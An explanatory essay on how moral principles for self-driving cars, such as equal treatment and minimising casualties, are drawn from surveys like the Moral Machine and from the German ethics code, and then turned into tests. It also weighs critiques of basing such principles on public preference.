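# Moral principles for self-driving cars and how they are turned into tests

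## Background: why a moral requirement is hard to test in a self-driving car

A self-driving car is controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perceive the road, plan a path and drive the car without a human driver. Engineers mostly test these systems for safety and obedience to traffic law, checking, for example, whether the car hits anything, stops at a red light or reaches its destination. A smaller group of researchers wants to test how the car behaves when its choices put one person in more danger than another. In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from "moral meta-principles", a few broad rules that they expect people across cultures to accept, such as treating people equally and keeping casualties low. Such rules are much harder to turn into tests than "stop at a red light", partly because of how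 the car works and partly because of ethics.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of an ADS as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the system compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception software then finds nearby objects, sorts them into classes such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The trajectory planner generates the car's path, and control software turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

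Whether a car meets a moral requirement depends on the earlier modules as well as the planner, which chooses the car's path. The planner relies on those modules for its representation of the scene, and a mistake there can determine who is in danger before the planner compares any paths.

One example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, for which the NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published the car's recorded data almost second by second. An Uber test vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph at night when its radar detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system dropped the record of her earlier movement, so the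 prediction software treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane. The system was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to guard against false alarms. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it struck her. The human operator, whose job was to step in, had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone.

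The pause reduced needless hard stops but put whoever was in front of the car in greater danger when the alarm was real, though none of these settings looks like a moral rule. Volvo later simulated how the car's factory braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, would have handled 20 variations of the woman's walk. The simulations assumed ideal sensors. The car avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

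Perception errors can also affect some groups of people more than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports a test of eight pedestrian detectors, all of which missed children more often than adults, with an average difference in miss rate of 20.14%. A planner that treats all detected pedestrians alike will still protect children less reliably if the detector misses them more often.

Newer systems make the moral choices harder to locate. Tesla's 2024 software replaced everything from camera input to steering and braking with one neural network. Many other "end-to-end" systems keep some internal structure, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, but their developers train the parts together towards the final driving plan. Nobody writes a rule about pedestrians in such a system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training usually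 has two phases. The network first imitates human drivers, which tends to copy their biases along with their skill. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for things like wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer interventions, and whoever sets the rewards decides how much each of these counts. A tester can't look up how the car treats people in the code and has to infer it from the car's behaviour. Tang and colleagues accordingly test the whole vehicle by feeding in a scene and observing the resulting drive.

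### Collisions that no manoeuvre avoids

An unavoidable collision is one in which every manoeuvre open to the vehicle leads to a crash, but the vehicle can still affect who or what is hit. In the example that opens Tang and colleagues' paper, a car cannot stop in time but can still steer. It will hit two pedestrians on a zebra crossing if it continues straight, or endanger its own two passengers if it swerves. Comparing the number of people at risk doesn't settle the choice, since there are two on each side. The passengers may feel that their car ought to protect them, while the pedestrians can reply that they were following the rules.

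Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that better technology will not eliminate such cases. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every future path ends in a crash. Even perfect sensing cannot guarantee that a car stays out of one while it shares the road with human drivers, pedestrians and wildlife. In Goodall's clearest example, a car is boxed in at a traffic light as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

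Whether a crash is unavoidable depends partly on the car's settings, however. Uber's software treated the Tempe crash as unavoidable because it capped its own braking at 7 metres per second squared. Tempe police calculated that the vehicle could have braked at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road. A scenario that presents a crash as unavoidable should therefore state which limits it assumes.

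Goodall also points out that a human driver decides how to crash in the moment, whereas an ADS follows logic that somebody developed months or years before. In its simplest form, that logic scores each path by adding up its possible outcomes:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path. The planner picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which ends well if the bus returns to its lane (unlikely) and in a severe crash if it doesn't. Whether squeezing past is worth trying depends on how likely the bus is to return to its lane and how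 much worse a severe crash is than a moderate one. Better sensors help only with estimating the likelihood. To compare the crashes, someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale, which Goodall considers the most morally difficult part of the formula.

### Everyday driving also moves risk

Many engineers doubt that unavoidable collisions deserve so much attention and would rather work on preventing crashes. But ordinary driving raises a milder version of the same moral question. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue that any manoeuvre in traffic redistributes risk among the people nearby. They cite a Google patent for a self-driving car that could move away from a truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. This shifts some risk from the self-driving car's passengers to the people in the small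 car.

To find out how people want such risks shared, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users on a screen. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. When one neighbouring car carried more people than the other, participants on average moved away from the fuller one, accepting a slightly higher overall chance of a crash to make hitting that car less likely. They did so even when they had to imagine themselves riding in the self-driving car.

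No single drive of this kind involves a dilemma. But when a company programs how much room its cars leave when passing, the whole fleet uses that distance, and over a million passes a small difference in it can change who gets hurt.

Some everyday choices also set safety against the traffic rules. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed 18 experts a video in which a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. The passenger has a meeting to get to. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in view. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the road markings.

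In hazard situations, the model in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) compares paths only by how well they protect human life. In other situations, comfort and mobility may count too. In testing, a single run of an unavoidable collision gives the tester an outcome to record, because the car hits one party or another. An everyday run nearly always ends with nobody hurt, so the tester has to measure gaps and speeds and estimate the risk to each person.

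### From a value to a requirement

People who ask for a "fair" car may mean quite different things. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, separates three levels: values, norms that specify what a value requires in a given context, and design requirements. In moral testing, the norms are called principles and the design requirements are called testable requirements, which are statements that an observable run could violate.

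Fairness is a value, and "treat people equally" is a more specific principle based on it. But no run of a car clearly violates that principle until someone specifies what has to be equal. A testable requirement specifies this, for example, "If two scenes differ only in the pedestrian's age, the car drives the same path in both." If the car brakes and steers left for an adult but continues straight for a child in an otherwise identical scene, it has broken the requirement, and anyone with the two recordings can check.

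Each step down involves a decision. Van de Poel illustrates this with privacy. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little personal data as possible, but if it means control, the app should let users decide what to share and with whom. Equal treatment on the road can also be read in two ways. When a car overtakes a slow van and then a cyclist, equal treatment could mean leaving both the same gap or exposing both to the same risk. Equal risk requires a wider gap for the cyclist, because a knock that dents the van could kill the rider. Both readings are sensible, but the car cannot follow both. A failed test therefore proves that the car broke the requirement, but how much it proves about fairness depends on how well the requirement captures that value.

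Software can help with part of this work. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write values down as explicit goals, derive requirements from them and check automatically for conflicts, using a medical body-sensor network as their case. Their method reveals conflicts early, while the people involved can still negotiate, but it does not determine which reading of a value is right.

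### The missing oracle

Even a precise requirement cannot be tested without a way to decide whether the output of a test run is right or wrong, which testers call a "test oracle". Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle is arithmetic. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe an oracle for driving that checks a recorded scenario against properties such as "no collision" and returns pass or fail for each.

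That oracle is useless when a collision is unavoidable, because it returns "fail" whatever the car does. Li and colleagues warn safety testers against such scenarios. If the car could not have coped within its normal capabilities, they count the failure as a false rejection, which reveals no defect in the car. Moral testers build these scenarios on purpose, so they need an oracle that can distinguish better ways of crashing from worse ones, but there is no agreed list of correct answers to build it from. Tang and colleagues say this is because individuals and countries differ in their ethical preferences and because people state moral principles in ordinary language that is hard to quantify. In the example with two pedestrians and two passengers, choosing "swerve" as the correct output favours the pedestrians, while choosing "go straight" favours the passengers.

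Some critics think it is a mistake to look for correct answers to moral test cases. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers who score vehicles on trolley-style problems misunderstand what philosophers' thought experiments are for, and do not measure what they think they are measuring. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues more broadly that a benchmark needs a ground truth, so nobody can benchmark ethics if there are no moral facts. But testers seem to need only an agreed answer. The rule about which side of the road to drive on works as an oracle, or standard for judging a test result, because a country has settled on a side, even though the choice is hardly a moral fact. Comparable agreement would be enough for a moral oracle. The first criticism is harder to answer, because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so people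 are unlikely to agree on one.

Even when nobody knows the right manoeuvre, a tester can expose unequal treatment by running a scene twice, changing only a detail that should make no difference, such as the pedestrian's gender. The car should behave the same way both times. Software engineers call such a required link between outputs a metamorphic relation.

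## Where the four principles come from

Comparing two runs of a scene works only if the tester already knows which changes should matter. Presumably, the car should respond differently if a wild boar replaces a pedestrian, but not if only the pedestrian's gender changes. Tang and colleagues use their moral meta-principles to decide which changes should matter, and they draw on surveys, policy and social science for these principles.

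### The principles and their support

In their wording, an ADS should:

- "seek equitable treatment for different individuals"
- "prioritize the protection of human life over the protection of other animal life"
- "tend to minimize the total casualties as much as possible"
- "take traffic conditions into account when making moral decision-making"

"Traffic conditions" could mean fog or congestion, but the explanation that accompanies this principle deals only with whether pedestrians obey the traffic rules.

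Tang and colleagues name four sources: the Moral Machine, an online survey about what self-driving cars should do in a crash; a German code of ethics from 2017; and two psychological theories, the theory of basic human values and moral foundations theory. They don't say how they got from these sources to the principles, for example how many sources had to agree or which candidates they rejected. Each principle comes with a paragraph citing some support for it, which the table sorts by source.

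| Principle | Moral Machine | German code | Moral foundations theory | Basic human values | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | None cited | Ban on distinctions by personal features | Fairness | None cited | None cited |
| Human life before animal life | Preference for sparing humans over pets | Priority of human life | None cited | None cited | Commentary on German law |
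| Low casualties | Preference for sparing more lives | None cited | None cited | None cited | Road safety as a goal; existing planners that reduce risk |
| Obedience to traffic rules | None cited | None cited | None cited | None cited | A separate survey question |

The theory of basic human values has no visible role in deriving the four principles. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed it to sort what people care about into ten broad values, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence, which he argues people in all cultures recognise but rank differently. It would be hard to derive a rule about crashes from these values. One of them, universalism, includes concern for the welfare of all people, which sounds like equal treatment, but it also includes concern for nature and so might count in favour of the boar.

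Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists use moral foundations theory to trace moral judgements to a few intuitive concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Tang and colleagues use only fairness, which they take to mean treating every individual equally. But Haidt has also understood fairness as proportionality, meaning that people get what they deserve, and in 2023 he and his colleagues split the concern into equality and proportionality. Fairness as proportionality would favour pedestrians who obey the rules over those who don't, which is closer to the traffic principle than to equal treatment. Tang and colleagues cite recent computer-science papers for both theories rather than the psychologists' own work.

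The support for the traffic principle comes from one scenario in a 2024 paper by Liu, Luo and Sheng, not from any of the four named sources. A girl is crossing on a red light straight ahead of the car, and an elderly woman is crossing on green in the lane it could swerve into. Most respondents (86%) chose to go straight and hit the girl. Tang and colleagues take this to suggest a consensus for protecting people who obey the law. However, some respondents may have chosen to go straight because they preferred not to intervene in the car's course. Asking again with the traffic lights swapped would help to separate the two motives.

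### What the Moral Machine measured

The Moral Machine itself provided better evidence on this point. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and made them choose between two outcomes, each of which killed somebody. A session contained 13 of these dilemmas. By publication, the site had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

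The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. To estimate how much each factor mattered, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a technique that market researchers use to find out which features of a product drive people's choices. For age, the calculation is:

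ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

The software varied the other features at random, so on average they cancel out and the difference reflects age. A score of 0 would mean that age made no difference overall, and a score of 1 would mean that everybody always saved the younger characters. The score was 0.49, roughly the result if people saved the younger group three times out of four.

Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. Respondents also tended to favour people who were crossing legally and people of higher social status. They had weaker preferences for the fit over the less fit, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. Their weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course.

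These are global averages, and Awad and colleagues found that countries fell into three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern one, though people there still favoured humans. Only the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally over people crossing illegally were about equally strong in all three clusters. If a meta-principle is supposed to hold across cultures, these two are good candidates. Tang and colleagues leave out the preference for pedestrians and support the preference for people crossing legally with a different survey.

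### What the German commission ruled

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The commission's 14 members, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and the president of the German automobile club. *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), by commission member Luetge, describes the code as a rare case, perhaps the only one, of a broad committee of independent experts setting out ethics for automated driving before regulation. "Independent" slightly overstates it, since two members were senior managers at Daimler and Volkswagen. Tang and colleagues cite Luetge's article rather than the code.

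Under the German Rule 7, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority" when a dangerous situation is unavoidable despite all precautions. As far as technology allows, manufacturers must program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. For example, a car should hit a dog to spare a person a broken arm. The principle that Tang and colleagues base on this rule is narrower, because it compares only human life with animal life.

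In its commentary, the commission concedes that the property half of the rule can cause harm. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and some property damage could take down a city's power grid and lead to injuries. The commission adopted the rule anyway because a workable rule that prevents harm in most cases seemed better than an ideal one that no car could yet follow. It also says that if nobody is at risk of injury, the car should protect "highly developed animals" before avoiding simple property damage.

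Rule 9 covers personal features and the number of victims, and has four parts:

- In unavoidable accidents, the commission strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and names age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.
- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".
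- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission reconciles the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries by looking at when the decision happens. A programmer who writes a rule for a whole fleet doesn't know whom the cars will hit. If the rule lowers the risk to every road user equally, even the people it eventually harms had reason to want it beforehand. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces everyone's risk of infection although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It refuses to conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It follows a 2006 Constitutional Court judgment that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

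If several people are already in imminent danger, it might be reasonable to require the manoeuvre that would kill the fewest. The members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

Rule 8 is awkward for anyone who wants to draw test cases from the code. The commission says that a choice between one human life and another depends so much on the situation that nobody can clearly standardise it or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. A court judging a driver afterwards can take special circumstances into account, but a programmer has to decide in advance and in general terms. The commission therefore mainly demands that manufacturers design cars to avoid such situations. Tang and colleagues draw on the code for tests that deliberately put cars into these situations, but they don't discuss Rule 8.

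### Choosing between the sources

The survey and the code conflict on age. Among preferences based on people's personal features, the respondents' strongest was for sparing the young, which rule 9 explicitly prohibits. Awad and colleagues noted the conflict themselves, but Tang and colleagues do not mention it. They cite the code for equal treatment and the survey for species and numbers, and they list age among the protected attributes, the personal features that must not affect how the car treats someone.

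They may well be right about age, but searching for widely shared values is not enough to reach that answer. It also takes a rule for choosing between sources. They never state one, so it has to be inferred from their choices.

Tang and colleagues cannot have ranked expert codes above surveys, because on casualties they adopt the survey respondents' preference for saving the larger group and leave out the commission's prohibition on offsetting victims. The commission also failed to agree on the hardest case. Nor can they have required that no source contradict a principle, since the survey would then rule out equal treatment and the code would make low casualties at least doubtful. If they had gone by the strength of public preference alone, they would have included favouring the young.

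A more complicated rule fits better. It keeps the stronger preferences from the survey, except those that rank people by personal features. This leaves species, numbers and legal crossing, which match the last three principles of Tang and colleagues. The rule excludes age, gender, fitness and social status because they are personal features, and the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course because they are too weak. But excluding preferences that rank people by personal features is itself the equal-treatment principle. Tang and colleagues have to assume that principle to read the survey this way, so it cannot be a survey finding like the others. Its support comes from the German code and one reading of fairness, and whether that support is enough is a separate question from how many people agree.

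None of the four principles settles the choice between two pedestrians and two passengers that opens their paper, because the numbers are equal, everyone is human and nobody has broken a traffic rule. The last part of rule 9 is relevant, because the passengers help create the risk and the pedestrians arguably do not. But the commission hesitates even here, since it also refuses to oblige car users to give up their own lives for others.

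### Other routes from literature to principles

Other researchers have gone through much the same literature and come out with different principles, partly because they started from different questions.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) bases its advice on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, from which it takes principles such as non-maleficence (not doing harm), dignity and justice. A group of 14 experts wrote it after the European Commission asked them for advice on driverless mobility. They held six formal meetings between June 2019 and June 2020, including a workshop where researchers, policymakers and industry representatives could propose changes to a draft. The group took this legal approach even though its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, was a co-author of the Moral Machine paper.

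The result was 20 recommendations, six on road safety, nine on data and algorithms and five on responsibility. Many deal with matters that no crash test could reveal, such as privacy, consent and compensation for victims. A few cover the same ground as the four principles but treat it differently:

- **Harm.** The first recommendation is that automated vehicles should reduce physical harm. As Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, quote it, the minimum is that they do not increase harm to their own users or to other road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving.
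- **Equality.** The fifth is to correct existing inequalities in safety. A car may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists so that they end up with the same level of protection as everyone else.
- **Unavoidable crashes.** In the sixth, the group doubts that anyone can regulate exactly what a car does in such a crash. It suggests that the behaviour may count as ethical if it results from the way the car continuously distributes risk, in pursuit of safety and of equality between types of road user.

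The fifth recommendation is close to the equal-risk reading of equal treatment, whereas Tang and colleagues look for identical behaviour towards people who differ in age or gender. The two can coexist, since the recommendation concerns types of road user rather than personal features. The sixth recommendation also means that testers should look at risk over thousands of journeys, because a single crash in which the car hits a cyclist is little evidence of whether it distributes risk fairly.

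The European group also thinks about traffic rules differently. In its fourth recommendation, it calls them a means to road safety, not an end in themselves, and asks when a car should be free to break one. Reed and colleagues, three of whom belonged to the group, discuss this question using two examples, exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement. They argue that no set of explicit rules can cover every situation a car will meet. Instead, they propose an "ethical goal function", a formula for weighing outcomes. Government bodies would define it with input from citizens, and could vary it by region and update it over time. Tang and colleagues consider whether the pedestrian, rather than the car, obeyed the traffic rules, and let the answer affect whom the car protects.

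A systematic review is a more transparent way to handle disagreement. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) includes one that Poszler first published with three co-authors in 2023. They searched four academic databases, then checked both the works cited by the publications they found and the works citing them. This left 101 publications on how ethical theories might guide a self-driving car's decisions. They read all of them in full and drew their categories from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand.

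They found five normative theories in use. Deontology judges an action by rules or duties, virtue ethics by the character it displays, and utilitarianism by its consequences. Contractualism is based on arrangements that everyone could accept, often ones that improve the position of whoever is worst off. Risk ethics concerns how to distribute the chance of harm. The other two categories were metaethics, which covers the nature of morality, and descriptive ethics, which includes surveys such as the Moral Machine.

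For each theory that could guide a car directly, the reviewers recorded the advantages and disadvantages that other authors had claimed. This record includes the conflict that Tang and colleagues pass over. The reviewers list as a disadvantage of surveys that acting on some of the stated preferences would discriminate against people based on personal characteristics and violate human dignity. They also describe a planning algorithm by Islam and Rashid (2018) that violates the equal-treatment principle by using age and gender to score the lives at stake.

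Poszler and her co-authors found drawbacks in every theory they reviewed, so they combine the theories in a model with three layers. The first is a cost function that scores possible paths, for example by risk and harm. The second consists of fixed rules and risk limits that exclude some paths altogether. The third supplies the weights and limits. Survey results can enter here, alongside contractualism, virtue ethics and other considerations, so public opinion has a defined role but does not decide everything. The model contains no actual weights, and a tester could not derive a pass or fail from it until somebody filled in the numbers. The reviewers say they are not making a moral claim about which theories a car ought to follow. They also warn that most of the literature comes from Europe and North America.

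Suryana and colleagues, whose cyclist scenario came up earlier, interviewed specialists in automated driving instead of collecting theories. Of the 35 they contacted, 18 agreed to take part, 12 from universities and six from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. Before showing the video, the researchers asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects mattered. They each coded the answers independently, then compared their codes and settled the differences by discussion.

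The analysis used meaningful human control, the idea that an automated system should respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act one way or another. The answers produced 13 categories of reasons. Some are clearly moral, such as safety, fairness, obeying regulations and environmental responsibility. Others are more practical, such as comfort, efficiency, adapting to local driving customs and giving a human driver enough warning to take over.

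Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the cyclist case. Safety always comes first. The car should do what is practical when strict obedience to the law would hinder comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, provided that safety does not suffer. It should obey the law by default, but limited exceptions are justifiable when a rule conflicts with a more important value. Only one expert, a specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said explicitly that the car should stay behind the cyclist.

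The experts' 13 categories overlap less with the four principles than one might expect. Under fairness, the experts spoke of treating road users equally whatever their wealth or social identity, and one included a duty to avoid harming animals. None of the categories is about comparing numbers of victims, perhaps because the interviewers asked about planning a manoeuvre rather than choosing whom to hit. That may also be why the experts discussed rule-breakers as hazards to anticipate rather than as potential victims to choose between. One expert wanted the car to detect a driver running a red light early enough to brake, and another wanted it to be ready for pedestrians and cyclists who enter a junction when the law gives no reason to expect them.

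## Whether surveys and expert codes can justify a principle

Tang and colleagues look for principles that people across cultures accept, and they treat surveys and an ethics code as evidence of that acceptance. They don't spell out how acceptance leads to a test, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. People widely share a preference about what a self-driving car should do.
2. A widely shared preference is a sound basis for a requirement on cars.
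3. Therefore, testers should check cars against that requirement.

The argument from expert codes replaces "people" with "experts". The first premise is a factual claim. The best-known evidence for it comes from the Moral Machine, whose results depend partly on which answers the researchers allowed.

### Whether people share the preferences

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which side to kill, and had no direct way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how self-driving cars should be programmed, taking one feature at a time. About half could choose only which group to save and which to kill. The rest could also choose to "treat the lives of men and women equally", or the equivalent for age, status and so on.

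When respondents had only two options, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Adding a third option, equal treatment, changed most of the results. With two options, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose it. Support for saving children over elderly people fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, and support for saving people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, according to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*.

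In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and other Moral Machine researchers object to the wording because the first two options mention killing and the third does not, which makes the third more attractive. One could just as accurately describe the third option as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray anticipated this problem and ran a second study with 843 Americans. This time the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), and a smaller majority chose it for age (61.1%). On obedience to the law, however, 53.1% preferred to spare rule-followers over rule-breakers. Awad and colleagues calculate that the new wording cut support for equality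 by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

On the question about the number of victims, 81.6% of participants in this second study chose to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer, relying on a table in the supplement, reports the reverse, which would undermine one of the Moral Machine's strongest findings. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, explain that the table misprints the two figures in reverse, and that Bigman confirmed this to them. The corrected figures also fit the first study, where 60.0% chose to save more lives and 39.7% chose equality, even though the wording there favoured equality.

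Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data of their own, from a page that visitors to the Moral Machine could open after the 13 dilemmas. It had nine sliders, one for each factor, and users could put any of them in the middle to express indifference. The final positions for 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers, the most common position was the middle. Status was the only factor on which the sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas. People had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas, but when asked directly they wanted status to make no difference.

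The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that users were reluctant to contradict those choices. This could explain why a preference for the young persisted on the sliders but not in Bigman and Gray's studies.

Another possible reason is that "treat equally" can mean several things. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal features have no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons but doesn't determine what the car does, so a programmer has to add a decision rule. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Always staying on course and choosing at random are both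 impartial, but the first gives the woman no chance, while the second gives each person an even chance.

In the study, each of 102 participants judged nine dilemmas, choosing between deliberately saving one side and following an impartial rule. The rule was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time, and did so most often when it meant staying on course (76%, against 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating). Their choices varied sharply with how the potential victims differed. They chose impartiality in 90% of cases between a man and a woman and 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, but in only 41% between a child and an elderly person. In the other 59%, they preferred to save the child.

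The sample is small, but together with the two earlier studies it shows which preferences are stable. Support for ignoring gender changes little with the wording, from 98% to 93% to 90%, while support for ignoring age drops from 77% to 61% to 41%.

An equal-treatment test checks for impartiality. If a tester swaps the pedestrian's gender and the car stays on course both times, the car passes, even though whoever stands in its path has no chance of being spared. A requirement of equal chances would need a different test.

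The first premise therefore has stronger support for some principles than for others. Most people want cars to save more lives even when they can choose to treat the groups equally. Equal treatment also has survey support that the Moral Machine could not provide, at least for gender and status. Support for equal treatment by age is doubtful, and only a slim majority would spare rule-followers. Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals, so the principle that puts human life first still depends on the Moral Machine. Their participants all lived in two Western countries, so their answers are weak evidence for a principle that people across cultures are supposed to share.

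In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered features of the situation, such as the number of people, but ignored personal features. The other took account of age, gender and status together. Although 89.9% preferred the first car, the result doesn't settle whether cars should consider age, because someone who wanted to give priority to children but not to the rich had no suitable car to choose.

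### From what people prefer to what is right

Suppose a perfect survey found that 95% of people everywhere wanted cars to save the larger group. This would show what people want, but the second premise requires a claim about what cars ought to do. Philosophers call inferring such a claim from the survey result alone, without a further reason, the is-ought fallacy.

Bigman and Gray use a thought experiment to show that what people prefer can differ from what cars should do. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should discriminate by race. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that smaller studies with similar dilemmas have found people favouring compatriots over foreigners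 and sometimes discriminating by race, class or disability. They add that some views now regarded as prejudice, such as the belief that women should be subordinate, were once almost universal.

The philosopher John Harris dismissed the Moral Machine altogether on grounds like these. He compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair agree that majorities can be wrong, but think Harris goes too far. Philosophers can be wrong too, and experiments have found that the order and wording of cases sway their judgements despite their training. Harris also objected that the researchers ignored the law on killing innocent people. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that a democracy can change its laws to reflect what people want, as long as it respects constitutional rights, so a conflict with current law doesn't prove that a preference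 is immoral.

Bonnefon denies that he and the other Moral Machine researchers meant to settle the ethical questions by poll. He says they included controversial factors such as status and fitness partly to make clear that "people shouldn't blindly follow our results".

Savulescu and colleagues offer two reasons why a public preference could support a requirement. The first is that moral intuitions count as evidence about what is right, unless they come from prejudice or error. Moral theories already depend on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, so it would be odd to exclude everybody else's. The evidence is stronger when people in very different cultures share an intuition. The second reason is democratic legitimacy. When a society is choosing between policies, public support counts in a policy's favour, though other considerations can outweigh it.

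If preferences are evidence, it matters whether respondents have thought about the question and are free of bias, but if preferences confer legitimacy, it matters more whether the sample represents the people who will live with the cars. The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, educated men who chose to take part, which weakens the survey's claim to legitimacy even if their intuitions are sound. Majority support is also less persuasive when the majority's interests conflict with a minority's. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, for example, imagine a population in which 70% are elderly and vote for cars to save the elderly.

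People's preferences can also conflict, and someone has to decide which to count. In earlier research that Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of participants said that cars should act to save the most lives. But when the same people rated how willing they would be to buy a car, one that protected them and their families scored 50 out of 100 and one that would sacrifice them scored 19. Savulescu and colleagues favour what people support as citizens over what they would buy as customers, because everyone could end up worse off if everyone programmed their own car to protect themselves. That is a moral and political judgement about the data, which a larger survey could not have provided.

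Expert codes avoid some of these difficulties because a commission can study the facts, hear objections and publish its reasons. But experts may disagree on the hardest questions, and even when they agree, someone still has to explain why their agreement makes a rule right. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Kirchmair finds that the German commission had no consistent explanation for its ban on offsetting victims. He also thinks the ban comes partly from German law, since most German legal scholars derive it from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. In his view, the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid programming cars to save the greater number, even if that means killing someone.

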